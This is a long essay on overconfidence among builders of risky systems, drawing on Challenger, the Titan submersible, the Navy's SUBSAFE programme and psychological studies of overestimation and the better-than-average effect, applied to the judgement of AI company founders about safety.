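The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster joint failed and let hot gas leak out. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

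The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, estimated the risk more simply, by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts with special care, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

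NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. On a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Like the executives March and Shapira described, the officials treated the record of other rockets as if it did not apply to their own.

The managers could point to 24 shuttle flights without a loss. If the chance of loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100 per cent. The unbroken record was therefore only about 1.3 times as probable on the managers' figure as on the engineers', which is hardly any evidence. The loss on the 25th flight was much more informative. The chance of losing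 at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 22 per cent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent on the managers', so a loss was nearly 900 times as probable on the engineers' figure. When NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68.

Feynman's main complaint was that officials treated near-failures as evidence of safety when they should have treated them as warnings. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. On one of them the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The crack is no evidence that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode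 either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

The same problem developed more slowly in the main engines. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials set the limit for blades at that same 1,375 seconds, abandoning the margin of two. They also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Officials had an argument for each change, and the changes let the shuttle keep flying on schedule.

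Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk from the engines. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers were more than 30 times as optimistic as NASA's, and the most pessimistic estimate came from an outsider. Four opinions can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to consider an estimator's position as well as their engineering knowledge.

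Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own estimate of the shuttle's risk. They may have been reassuring the government to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had hardly been talking to their engineers. Several leaders and employees of frontier AI companies, by contrast, talk openly about catastrophe, and some give it a far higher probability than the shuttle engineers gave the loss of a shuttle. AI founders are more likely to overrate their company's ability to manage the danger than to deny that the danger exists.

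The shuttle's flight software impressed Feynman. It ran to more than 250,000 lines, and after the developers had checked it, a separate group tested it again as if it were a sceptical customer. Everybody treated an error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin, which had happened only about six times. The software team worked for the same agency and under the same senior managers as the rest of the shuttle programme, yet Feynman saw no sign there of people gradually fooling themselves. Part of the reason is that a program, unlike a booster, can fail safely many times in a simulator. But the testing also depended on managers' support, and shortly before the accident some managers had suggested cutting the tests as an unnecessary expense.

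### Titan: a builder who trusted his alarm

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, which lies about 3,800 metres below the surface. All five people aboard died, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of the company OceanGate. Submersibles for such depths normally have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. Rush had built a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends because it was lighter, held five people and was cheaper to transport.

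The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the fullest account of what Rush thought of the danger. He claimed that the hull was strong, and he repeatedly told people who doubted it that sensors listening for the sounds of the hull giving way would provide enough warning for the submersible to get back to the surface. He believed he would stay in control even if something went wrong, because he would know in time to act.

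The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) concludes that OceanGate had never shown that the acoustic system would consistently give enough warning. A University of Washington engineer who worked on the project told the Coast Guard that the system was meant to show, between dives, whether the hull was wearing out. He did not think it could predict a sudden failure during a dive. OceanGate's staff said that a pilot had to abandon a dive when the display turned yellow, but investigators found no such written rule and no dive abandoned for that reason. A former director of engineering said his team had wanted an audible alarm but Rush was totally against it.

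Many people warned him, and their warnings were quite specific:

- In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull. Rush told a two-hour meeting that he had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the right way to work was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him four days later. When he complained to the workplace safety regulator, the company sued him.
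- That spring more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established practices. He telephoned the chairman of the committee behind it to complain, and said he was leaving the association.
- In April 2019 the owner of another submersible, who had been a passenger on a test dive, heard cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that they suggested a local flaw that was getting worse, and asked what Rush's "go/no-go criteria" were. Rush answered that he planned up to five more dives to collect data.
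- The director of engineering, Tony Nissen, then refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic. Rush agreed to more test dives. In May a pilot with a torch found a long crack in the hull. Nissen said Rush told him that someone had to take the blame for the hull and that it would be Nissen, whom the company then fired.

The crack should have changed Rush's opinion of his own judgement, since two of his directors had rightly doubted that hull. According to one former director, he wanted to grind the crack out and dive again within three weeks. Tests in a pressure tank finally persuaded the company to scrap the hull. OceanGate then built another carbon-fibre hull. After 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, the company began carrying paying passengers to the Titanic in 2021.

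In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as the second hull neared the surface. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the monitoring data from that season showed serious structural damage, and that people at OceanGate had failed to review the data, misunderstood it or ignored it. The NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also faulted the company's analysis. By 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering. The alarm Rush relied on had been useful, though not in the way he expected. Someone had to study its data between dives and be able to keep the submersible ashore, and he had dismissed or lost the people most likely to do that.

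Rush had once accepted outside inspection. A classification society, which checks vessels against engineering standards, had approved OceanGate's first submersible, a steel one, and Rush had sought Coast Guard certification for it. He moved away from such checks when they began to hinder his business. He said that the societies held back innovation and that regulators did not match his technical level. OceanGate's safety manual included his statement that no job was too important to do safely, but only four of its 155 pages covered safety procedures for diving.

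Rush piloted the submersible himself, which is strong evidence that he believed it was safe, but he also misled people. In 2019 OceanGate told customers it had cancelled the season because of trouble with the support ship, and did not mention the crack in the hull. It also counted the scrapped hull's 49 dives towards the new hull's record. Rush may have deceived customers about the details while believing that the submersible was basically sound, and the Coast Guard blames both overconfidence and money. OceanGate had spent its customers' payments on running costs, so it could not easily afford to stop. Rush's willingness to risk his life did not make the hull safe. The argument that AI founders must be careful because an AI catastrophe would kill them too has the same flaw.

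### Submarines and naval reactors

Sixty years before the Titan disaster, the US Navy had a similar one. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on a test dive off Cape Cod with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought a joint in a seawater pipe had probably burst. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested some of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard, but it sent the submarine to sea without testing most of the others.

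The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within the year. It deliberately covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the parts that let a flooding submarine get back to the surface. For each part, builders have to produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. A welder's reputation and the submarine's record of safe dives don't count. If the record for a part is missing, the shipyard has to test the part again or replace it.

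The programme also divides authority. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate group of engineers has accepted as safe. A third office checks that both have followed the rules, and auditors from outside the shipyard inspect its work. A submarine without certification may not dive to its full depth, even if an admiral urgently wants it to. OceanGate had given Rush all of these jobs. Its employees described him as chief executive, safety officer and main pilot at once, and a retired admiral on its board could not remember a director ever disagreeing with one of his plans.

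The Navy runs its reactors on similar principles. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the nuclear propulsion programme, kept representatives at the shipyards who reported to him rather than to the shipyards' managers. Examiners still board each nuclear ship to test its crew, and a crew that fails may have to stop operating the reactor until it has retrained. The Navy reports that it has had no reactor accidents since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The programme didn't depend on Rickover being modest, which he wasn't, because his representatives checked other people's work regardless of how he or they felt about it.

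The record of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, looks impressive. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a committee of Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21. In 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain near Guam at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine home.

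Some of the improvement must have causes other than SUBSAFE, because submarines of the 1920s were primitive, and designs, steel and training would have got better anyway. The figures also come from the Navy, which is proud of the programme. And the Navy had two advantages that an AI company lacks. Engineers in 1963 already knew what a sound pipe joint was and how to test for one, and the Navy did not risk losing customers to a competitor if a submarine left the shipyard late.

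### What famous disasters can show

It is hard to learn from Challenger and Titan whether confidence causes disasters, because they are well known for ending badly, and nobody appoints a commission to study confident builders whose machines worked. Suppose 1,000 people build dangerous machines, 900 of them confident and 100 full of doubt, and 2 per cent of each group have a catastrophe. The confident builders will cause 18 disasters and the doubters 2. Anyone who reads only the accident reports will find that nine out of ten disasters had a confident builder and may conclude that confidence is deadly, even though both groups faced the same risk.

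The same difficulty applies to warnings. We know that Lochridge and the professionals who signed the letter were right because Titan imploded. Plenty of inventors have ignored worried experts and succeeded, and no one has counted them. The Coast Guard's investigators knew Titan had imploded when they interpreted Rush's emails, and his decisions probably looked less reckless when he made them, at least to the people who admired him. The objection is therefore correct about frequency, because we can't use these two cases to estimate how often confident builders are wrong or how likely a particular AI founder is to be wrong.

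Some of the evidence avoids the objection because it wasn't selected for bad outcomes. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues studied traders from ordinary banks, including successful ones, and found that a stronger illusion of control was associated with worse performance. Ullian counted the rockets that flew as well as those that failed. Other evidence comes from comparisons within a single organisation. NASA's managers and engineers were estimating the risk of the same shuttle, and the flight software and the boosters belonged to the same programme. The Navy built submarines both before and after 1963. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, but in each the organisation's general competence and good intentions stay roughly the same while the checks, or the people making the estimate, differ.

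A single disaster can also refute a general claim, though it can't establish a rate. Rush had years of experience with submersibles, a written safety policy, his own monitoring system and his life at stake, and he was still wrong. His case shows that these don't guarantee a builder is careful enough.

The cases also suggest asking builders, before the outcome is known, what would make them stop. When the passenger who heard the hull cracking asked Rush this, he replied with the number of dives he still wanted to make. A Navy shipyard could have answered from its written requirements, and someone other than the manager could have enforced them.

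## Overconfidence in one's own ability

Stockton Rush made three mistakes about Titan that are easy to confuse. He thought the hull was stronger than it was, he thought he understood submersibles better than the people who regulate and classify them, and he was surer of both opinions than his test dives justified. A person can make any one of these mistakes without the others, and under some conditions making one makes another less likely.

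Many researchers now use Moore and Healy's names for the three errors. Overestimation is thinking one performs better or has more control than one does, so the illusion of control is one form of it. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants.

All three can occur at an AI company. Suppose an outside auditor hides 20 faults in a copy of the newest model made by Larch, the imaginary fifth company, and asks Larch's testers to find them. The testers hand over a list of suspected faults, without knowing which are real, and it includes 10 of the hidden ones. If they think they found 14, they have overestimated their performance. If they think they did better than a rival's testers, who found 12 on the same task, they have overplaced themselves. Overprecision takes more than one audit to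 detect. Suppose that in each audit the testers give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains their score. If the score falls outside the range in half of the audits, they are overprecise.

Larch's testers could also overestimate and underplace themselves at once, if they believed that they found 14 faults and that their rivals found 17. Evidence of overestimation weakens a founder's absolute claim, while evidence of overplacement weakens the relative one. Moore and Healy searched the literature for the word "overconfidence" and found that about 64 per cent of the empirical studies measured overestimation, 31 per cent overprecision and only 5 per cent overplacement. Researchers have published many more studies of overplacement under other names, such as the better-than-average effect. Still, a critic who cites "the research on overconfidence" against a founder's relative claim is mostly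 citing studies of overestimation and overprecision.

About three quarters of the studies of overestimation used a method that can't separate it from overprecision. In a typical one, researchers asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they were of their answer. People who were surer than they were accurate on such questions overrated both their score (overestimation) and how certain their knowledge was (overprecision). Similarly, a founder who says the company would notice a dangerous model in time may think too highly of the company's tests, or may have a fair opinion of them and hold it too firmly.

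### Why people feel better than others at easy things

Moore and Healy explain overestimation and overplacement with one model. After doing something, people have imperfect information about how well they did and worse information about how well others did, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand.

Suppose a group is about to take a ten-question quiz, and everyone expects to score 5 and expects the others to do the same. The quiz turns out to be easy, and the typical person feels they got 8 right, 3 more than they expected. The quiz could have been easy, the person could be good at it or lucky, or the feeling could be wrong. If all three were equally uncertain beforehand, a sensible person attributes one of the extra points to each.

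The person's estimate of their own score should include the ease of the quiz and their own skill, but not the misleading feeling. Their estimate of other people's scores should include only the ease of the quiz, since their own skill does nothing for anyone else. So the self-estimate moves two thirds of the way from the expectation to the truth, and the estimate of others moves one third:

own score = 5 + ⅔ × (8 − 5) = 7

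others' score = 5 + ⅓ × (8 − 5) = 6

Both figures should be 8, so people have underestimated themselves by one point. They have also overplaced themselves, because the typical person thinks they beat others by a point when they actually tied.

If the quiz is hard and the true average is 2, the same arithmetic gives:

own score = 5 + ⅔ × (2 − 5) = 3

others' score = 5 + ⅓ × (2 − 5) = 4

Now people overestimate their own scores by one point and believe they did worse than everybody else. The formula for one's own score is the same as the one for errors about control, with a weight of two thirds, and the second formula adds the comparison with others. As with control, people can make these errors without being vain. They don't have to be perfect reasoners either, since Moore and Healy's predictions assume only that a person's estimate ends up somewhere between the old expectation and the new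 evidence.

To test the model, they gave 82 students 18 quizzes each, on subjects such as science, films and sport. A third of the quizzes were easy, a third were of medium difficulty and a third were hard. The students earned money for their scores and for accurate guesses, both about themselves and about a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before the quizzes they expected 5.36 on average for themselves and 5.36 for the other person, so they did not start out feeling superior. Their guesses after taking each quiz, but before learning their scores, came out as the model predicts:

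| Quiz | True average score | Average guess of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column adjusts for whether each student actually did better than the other person. Practice did not eliminate the errors, even though the students learned their scores after every quiz. If the errors come from reasonable guesswork, as Moore and Healy think, practice has little to correct.

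Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. When students were about 90 per cent sure that a range contained the true score, it did so 73 per cent of the time, and only 55 per cent of the time before a quiz, when they knew least. The model does not explain overprecision. It does imply that people who know their own performance precisely should make smaller errors about it, and the students with the narrowest ranges did overestimate and underestimate themselves less.

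### Kruger's jokes and jugglers

Justin Kruger found in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves below average on hard tasks. He asked 37 Cornell students to estimate their percentile among their classmates on eight abilities, with 50 as average. Their average estimates were 65 for driving, 64 for riding a bicycle, 61.5 for saving money and 59 for using a computer mouse, but only 28 for chess, 26.5 for juggling and 25 for programming. For telling jokes they rated themselves close to average.

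Kruger's explanation was egocentrism. When people are asked how they compare with others, they think about their own ability and hardly consider that others also find driving easy and juggling hard. Students in Moore and Healy's study gave similar weight to their own scores, but in Moore and Healy's model this is a reasonable use of the best information available. Both explanations lead to the same predictions about which tasks will make people feel superior.

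Kruger's study had only 37 students, all from one course. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) repeated it with a preregistered plan and 691 American online workers, 240 of whom saw Kruger's original wording. They again rated themselves above average on all four easy abilities and below average on chess (41), juggling (32) and programming (41), though the below-average effect was weaker than in the original. They again rated their ability to tell jokes near the middle.

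The other participants saw easier or harder versions of the same abilities. People who imagined driving an automatic car in their own country put themselves at 66. Those who imagined driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, put themselves at 41. A different description of driving was enough to make people feel worse at it than others instead of better.

The pattern held when Korbmacher and colleagues compared tasks in their replication, but a secondary result was that it did not hold reliably when they compared people. Among participants who saw the original wording, those who rated the eight abilities as harder overall placed themselves slightly higher, not lower. A founder who talks more than others about how hard AI safety is may therefore be no humbler about their own rank.

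### Is being careful hard?

The tendency to think oneself better than average depends on the task, which creates a difficulty for anyone who accuses AI founders of bias. The usual accusation is that, because most people think they are better than average, we should expect founders to believe they are more careful than others whether or not it is true. But making advanced AI safe is extremely hard, as Pachocki and others at the companies admit. If the founders are like Moore and Healy's students, they should think their rivals are doing better at it than they are, so a founder who claims to be ahead would be going against the bias.

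People overestimate their own performance most on hard tasks. On this model, we should expect AI companies to think their safety work is going better than it is, even if they are modest about how it compares with their rivals'.

A critic can reply that founders are comparing themselves with others on being careful, which may feel easy, rather than on solving alignment, which is hard. Any conscientious person can take the danger seriously, worry about it, order tests and write a safety policy. Founders also see their own company's arguments about whether to release a model, but not those inside other companies. Moore and Healy similarly use their model to explain why people claim superiority more readily on common behaviour that others can't observe, such as honesty, than on common behaviour that others can see, such as friendliness. People know less about others' hidden behaviour, so they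 rely more on their prior expectations.

If the reply is right, a founder could make both errors at once, ranking the company too high against others on caring about safety and overestimating its success in achieving it. But this is an inference from the model. No one has asked AI founders how hard they find it to be careful, or measured where they would rank themselves on different parts of the job. Ordering a test is easy, while keeping a hostile government's hackers away from a model's weights and giving up a profitable release are not. The reply is most convincing about the easy parts, which are the weakest evidence of whether a company is safe.

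A second reply concerns what founders expected at the start. In the quiz example everybody expected the same score for themselves as for others, whereas people who founded a company because they distrusted an existing one expected their own to do better. Suppose a founder expects 5 for their own company and only 3 for its rivals, and the task is so hard that everybody's true score is 2. The founder's own result is 3 points below expectation. As before, two of those points come off the estimate for the founder's own company, giving 3, and one comes off the estimate for the rivals, giving 2. The difficulty of the task has reduced the founder's feeling of superiority, but the founder still believes that the company is a point ahead, although all the companies are equally bad. In this example, any initial gap of more than one point would survive, and a founder whose low opinion of the rivals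 was accurate would be right to keep some of it.

### What business owners expect

Researchers have studied ordinary founders much more than founders of AI companies. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become small-business owners. About half were in retail, and most of the rest were in services, construction, manufacturing and similar trades. The researchers asked owners for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would succeed.

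On average, the owners rated their own businesses' chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third of them rated their own chances at 10 out of 10. Sixty-eight per cent rated their own chances higher than those of similar businesses, 27 per cent rated them the same and 5 per cent rated them lower. Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 per cent of new businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

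Some of this optimism may have been justified. The typical owner in the survey had already been in business for a year, so the firms that failed in their first months had mostly dropped out. Some of the older figures count the sale of a thriving shop as a discontinued business, though its owner would probably call it a success. And 5.9 is a fairly sober estimate for similar firms. But the owners can't have been right to rate their own chances above those of similar firms, unless the sample happened to contain unusually good businesses, because on the whole they were rating themselves above one another.

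Cooper and colleagues also checked whether owners with better prospects were more confident. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience in the trade, number of partners and starting capital, explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well prepared ones, and owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were as hopeful as those who had just started. If AI founders are similar, their confidence would be a poor guide to which of their companies were well prepared.

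The owners answered the survey after they had invested their money, and the typical one was working at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suspected that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. Their survey can't distinguish this from the possibility that optimistic people are more likely to open businesses. Klusowski and colleagues' experiments with boxes favoured the second explanation, but their participants had much less at stake than the owners did.

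Cooper and colleagues saw a possible benefit in owners' optimism, since hopeful owners may work harder and so make their hopes come true. The evidence for that idea is thin. *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck's review of a book by Moore, describes an experiment in which researchers made some people optimistic about their score on a test and others pessimistic. The optimistic group did no better, though onlookers had predicted that it would. Krueger and Heck also report that confidence can make people complacent when a task needs effort as well as ability. Complacency would be a particular problem at an AI company, where part of the job is to look for evidence that the product is dangerous.

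### Competing with other confident people

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the decision to enter a market, using a game whose odds they could control. At the start of each round, every player had $10 and learned whether the market had room for two, four, six or eight firms. The players decided at the same time whether to enter. Anyone who stayed out kept the $10. Successful entrants shared $50 according to their rank, so in a market with room for four, the top four gained $20, $15, $10 and $5. The remaining entrants each lost $10. If nine players entered that market, the five losers lost as much in total as the four winners gained, and with ten or more, the entrants lost money as a group.

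In half of the 24 rounds the ranking was random. In the other half it depended on skill at puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events. Nobody learned their rank until the game was over. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. A general taste for gambling could not explain this difference, because the same people played both kinds of round. Players also forecast how many others would enter, which let Camerer and Lovallo check whether they had simply underestimated the number of entrants. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the main cause was people's overconfidence in their relative skill.

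For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told volunteers in advance that skill would affect their earnings. This attracted people who thought they were good at quizzes. Each of them should have realised that the others had volunteered for the same reason, but excess entry was highest in these sessions. Camerer and Lovallo called this oversight reference-group neglect.

Someone who founds an AI company in order to be the careful one could have a well-founded high opinion of her own carefulness and still overestimate how she ranks among her competitors. If only the most careful tenth of the people capable of starting such a company ever did so, a founder more careful than 93 per cent of all those capable would be more careful than only about 30 per cent of the actual founders.

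Some people who believe they are exceptionally careful are right and others overestimate their carefulness, so selecting for this belief also selects disproportionately for people who make this mistake. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for everyone.

Reference-group neglect may apply less well to AI founders than to the quiz players. The players knew nothing about the other people in the room, whereas the Amodeis, Sutskever and their colleagues had worked for years at the company whose carefulness they came to doubt. They had better information than the players, although some of it came from people who had quarrelled with their bosses. But knowing one rival well does not mean knowing the rest, and founders may overlook companies that come later. When Altman emailed Musk in 2015 about building AI before Google did, he could not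 have allowed for the companies that OpenAI's own staff would later found.

The experiment has also been hard to replicate. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) reran the game with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that people entered more when the ranking depended on skill. Among volunteers who knew beforehand that skill would count, entry went down instead of up, mainly because the women in those sessions did worse than the men on the sports quiz and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka replaced the quiz with adding up numbers, at which men and women were equally good, and found no effect of skill or self-selection.

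The effect appears or disappears depending on the sex of the players and the choice of quiz, so it is not a secure basis for judging anyone, even if the original, mostly male sessions are arguably a better match for AI founders, most of whom are men. Founders could still easily make the mistake of reference-group neglect, and it is worth asking them whether they have considered it, but the experiments don't establish that people usually make it.

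### Choosing the hard task

Difficulty also affects market entry. Jason Collins's online chapter *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and others in which too many people entered an industry that looked easy and too few entered one that looked hard. Yet entrepreneurs do enter hard industries, and seem confident when they do. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) tries to explain why.

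In each of two experiments, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard quiz and then chose which one to compete on for a prize. Their chance of winning rose with their rank among those who chose the same quiz. In the second experiment, they could also decline to compete and take a small gamble instead. Of the 160, 103 competed on the easy quiz, 33 competed on the hard one and 24 took the gamble. The easy quiz was so crowded that 81 of the 103 would have had a better chance of winning on the hard one.

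People chose the quiz on which they thought they beat others, and how many questions they thought they had answered correctly made little difference. Cain and colleagues asked half of the participants to estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own decision, but 65 per cent of this group still chose the easy quiz, against 64 per cent of the other half. The participants had thought about their competitors and still thought they were better, which is somewhat different from neglecting them.

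The 33 people who chose the hard quiz are the closest thing in this research to the founder of an AI company, because they decided they were good at a task that most people found discouraging. They did do better than the group as a whole, answering 2.3 questions out of 10 correctly on average, compared with 1.9 for all 160 participants. They guessed that they were about a quarter of a point ahead of the average, which if anything underestimated their lead. But they thought they had answered 5.3 questions correctly, more than twice their true score.

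These people were right about how they compared with others but badly wrong about their own performance. The sample was only thirty-three people, and a logic and maths quiz has no standard of "careful enough". Still, a founder could make the same mistake, correctly believing that the company is better at safety than its rivals while greatly overestimating how much of the problem it has solved. The mistake is hard to notice from inside the company, because every comparison with a rival confirms that the company is better.

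Cain and colleagues think that two forces oppose each other on hard tasks. Difficulty makes people feel inferior to others, while self-selection brings in those who don't feel that way. Depending on which force is stronger, the people who enter may overplace themselves, underplace themselves or judge their standing correctly. Critics of AI founders therefore have no general rule to apply. Moore and Healy's model describes people who had to take a hard quiz, so it doesn't show that founders, who chose their work, avoid overplacing themselves. The research on self-selection doesn't show that they do overplace themselves.

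### Are founders different from other people?

Most of these experiments compare people's beliefs with the truth. Other studies test whether founders are more overconfident than people in other jobs, and the answer depends on the comparison group.

Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag (2015) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees, using measures of overconfidence that paid people according to their answers, so boasting could cost them money. Entrepreneurs and managers did not differ, and both groups were more overconfident than employees. The average entrepreneur was also no more optimistic than a successful manager. Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025), in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, made the same comparison in a survey of 2,404 people with money at stake, and found that entrepreneurs and managers were both by disposition more optimistic than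 employees.

Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022), in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, pooled 62 studies and found that three kinds of overconfidence (overestimation, overplacement and overprecision) had different effects in different phases of founding a business. This is another reason not to treat founders' overconfidence as one thing.

If AI companies follow the general pattern, a professional manager who took over from Altman or Amodei would probably be about as confident as they are, and so would the executives at Google who oversee DeepMind. Employees might be less confident, which could be one reason warnings often come from them, though they also have less to lose from a delay. The surveys can't show whether confident people rise to the top or whether being in charge makes people confident. Fast and Gruenfeld's experiments on power suggest that at least some of the confidence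 comes from being in charge.

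## The belief that one is more careful and more moral than others

Researchers can compare how well people think they did on a quiz with their actual scores, but there is no such score for carefulness or honesty. Most of the evidence on how people rate their own carefulness therefore comes from surveys that ask them to compare themselves with others. The most famous of these surveys is about driving.

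### Drivers

Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked people in Sweden and the United States to rank themselves among the drivers taking part, and reminded them that any group must have a safest and a least safe driver. Of the participants who ranked their safety, 88 per cent of the Americans and 77 per cent of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. The others ranked their skill, and 93 per cent of the Americans and 69 per cent of the Swedes placed themselves in the better half. Only 161 people took part, so each percentage is based on a few dozen answers.

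Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the survey with a preregistered plan and 1,203 Americans. On a close copy of Svenson's scale, about 93 per cent put themselves above the middle for safety and 91 per cent for skill. On a scale that let people mark themselves as exactly average, the figure for safety hardly changed (91 per cent), but skill fell to 78 per cent. These drivers compared themselves with everyone in their state, not with the people in a room. Adults who fill in online questionnaires may be safer than the other drivers in their state, but it is hard to believe that nine in ten of them are.

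One objection to surveys like these is that most drivers can in fact be safer than the mean. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the mean is one accident each, and nine of the ten are safer than average. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* gives real data sets in which between 70 and 90 per cent of drivers are safer than the mean. The objection is good against surveys that ask people to compare themselves with "the average driver". It doesn't apply to Svenson's, because he asked for a rank, and only half of a group can be in its safer half.

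Svenson didn't measure how well anybody drove, but *Self-preserving assessments of skill?* (1996) reports a study in which an instructor assessed more than 100 drivers who had already rated themselves. Their self-ratings were unrelated to the skill the instructor saw, but were related to the instructor's comments and to what the drivers had said about themselves earlier. The paper's explanation is that people's opinion of their driving becomes fixed as they gain experience, and stays wrong if nothing contradicts it. Most careless drives end without an accident, so a careless driver can go for years without finding out that they are careless, and the same could be true of a careless AI company.

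### How large the effect is

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above their average peer. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 124 published articles with 291 samples and more than 950,000 people. Five samples supplied most of those people, and the other 286 contained about 45,000.

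The overall effect was 0.78, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.84. This measure is a relative of Cohen's *d* that needs only one group of people:

effect = (average self-rating − middle of the scale) / SD

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.78 means that about 78 per cent of people rate themselves above the middle of the scale. In some studies, people rated themselves and the average person on separate scales, so the calculation uses the difference between the two ratings.

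The size of the effect depends a great deal on what people are rating:

| What people rated | Effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 164 |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 65 |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 7 |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | the same 7 |
| Good qualities | 0.92 | 36 |
| Bad qualities (people think they have less of them) | 0.62 | the same 36 |

Moore and Healy's model predicts the reversal for hard abilities, where people tend to rate themselves below others. Taking the danger of AI seriously is more like a trait than an ability, so we should expect founders to claim superiority in that more readily than in making a powerful model safe.

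Students showed the effect no more strongly than other people did (0.77 against 0.78). In the 11 studies that compared Western and East Asian participants directly, the effect was 0.98 for Westerners and 0.40 for East Asians. But on qualities such as loyalty and cooperation, which only three studies covered, East Asians showed the effect as strongly as Westerners. People seem to rate themselves furthest above others on the qualities that those around them admire. At a company whose founders say they started it for the sake of safety, carefulness is presumably one of those qualities.

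Zell and colleagues tested whether journals' preference for positive results had inflated their estimate. They looked for a shortage of small studies with weak effects. One method for filling in such missing studies raised the estimate when it should have lowered it, largely because of the five giant samples. They also recalculated the effect under different assumptions about how strongly journals had filtered the results. Under the harshest assumption, the overall effect fell from 0.78 to 0.50, which is still medium-sized. The effect for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09, so the evidence that people overrate their abilities, as opposed to their characters, could be mostly an artefact of selective publication. They included no unpublished studies, most of which they describe as classroom demonstrations.

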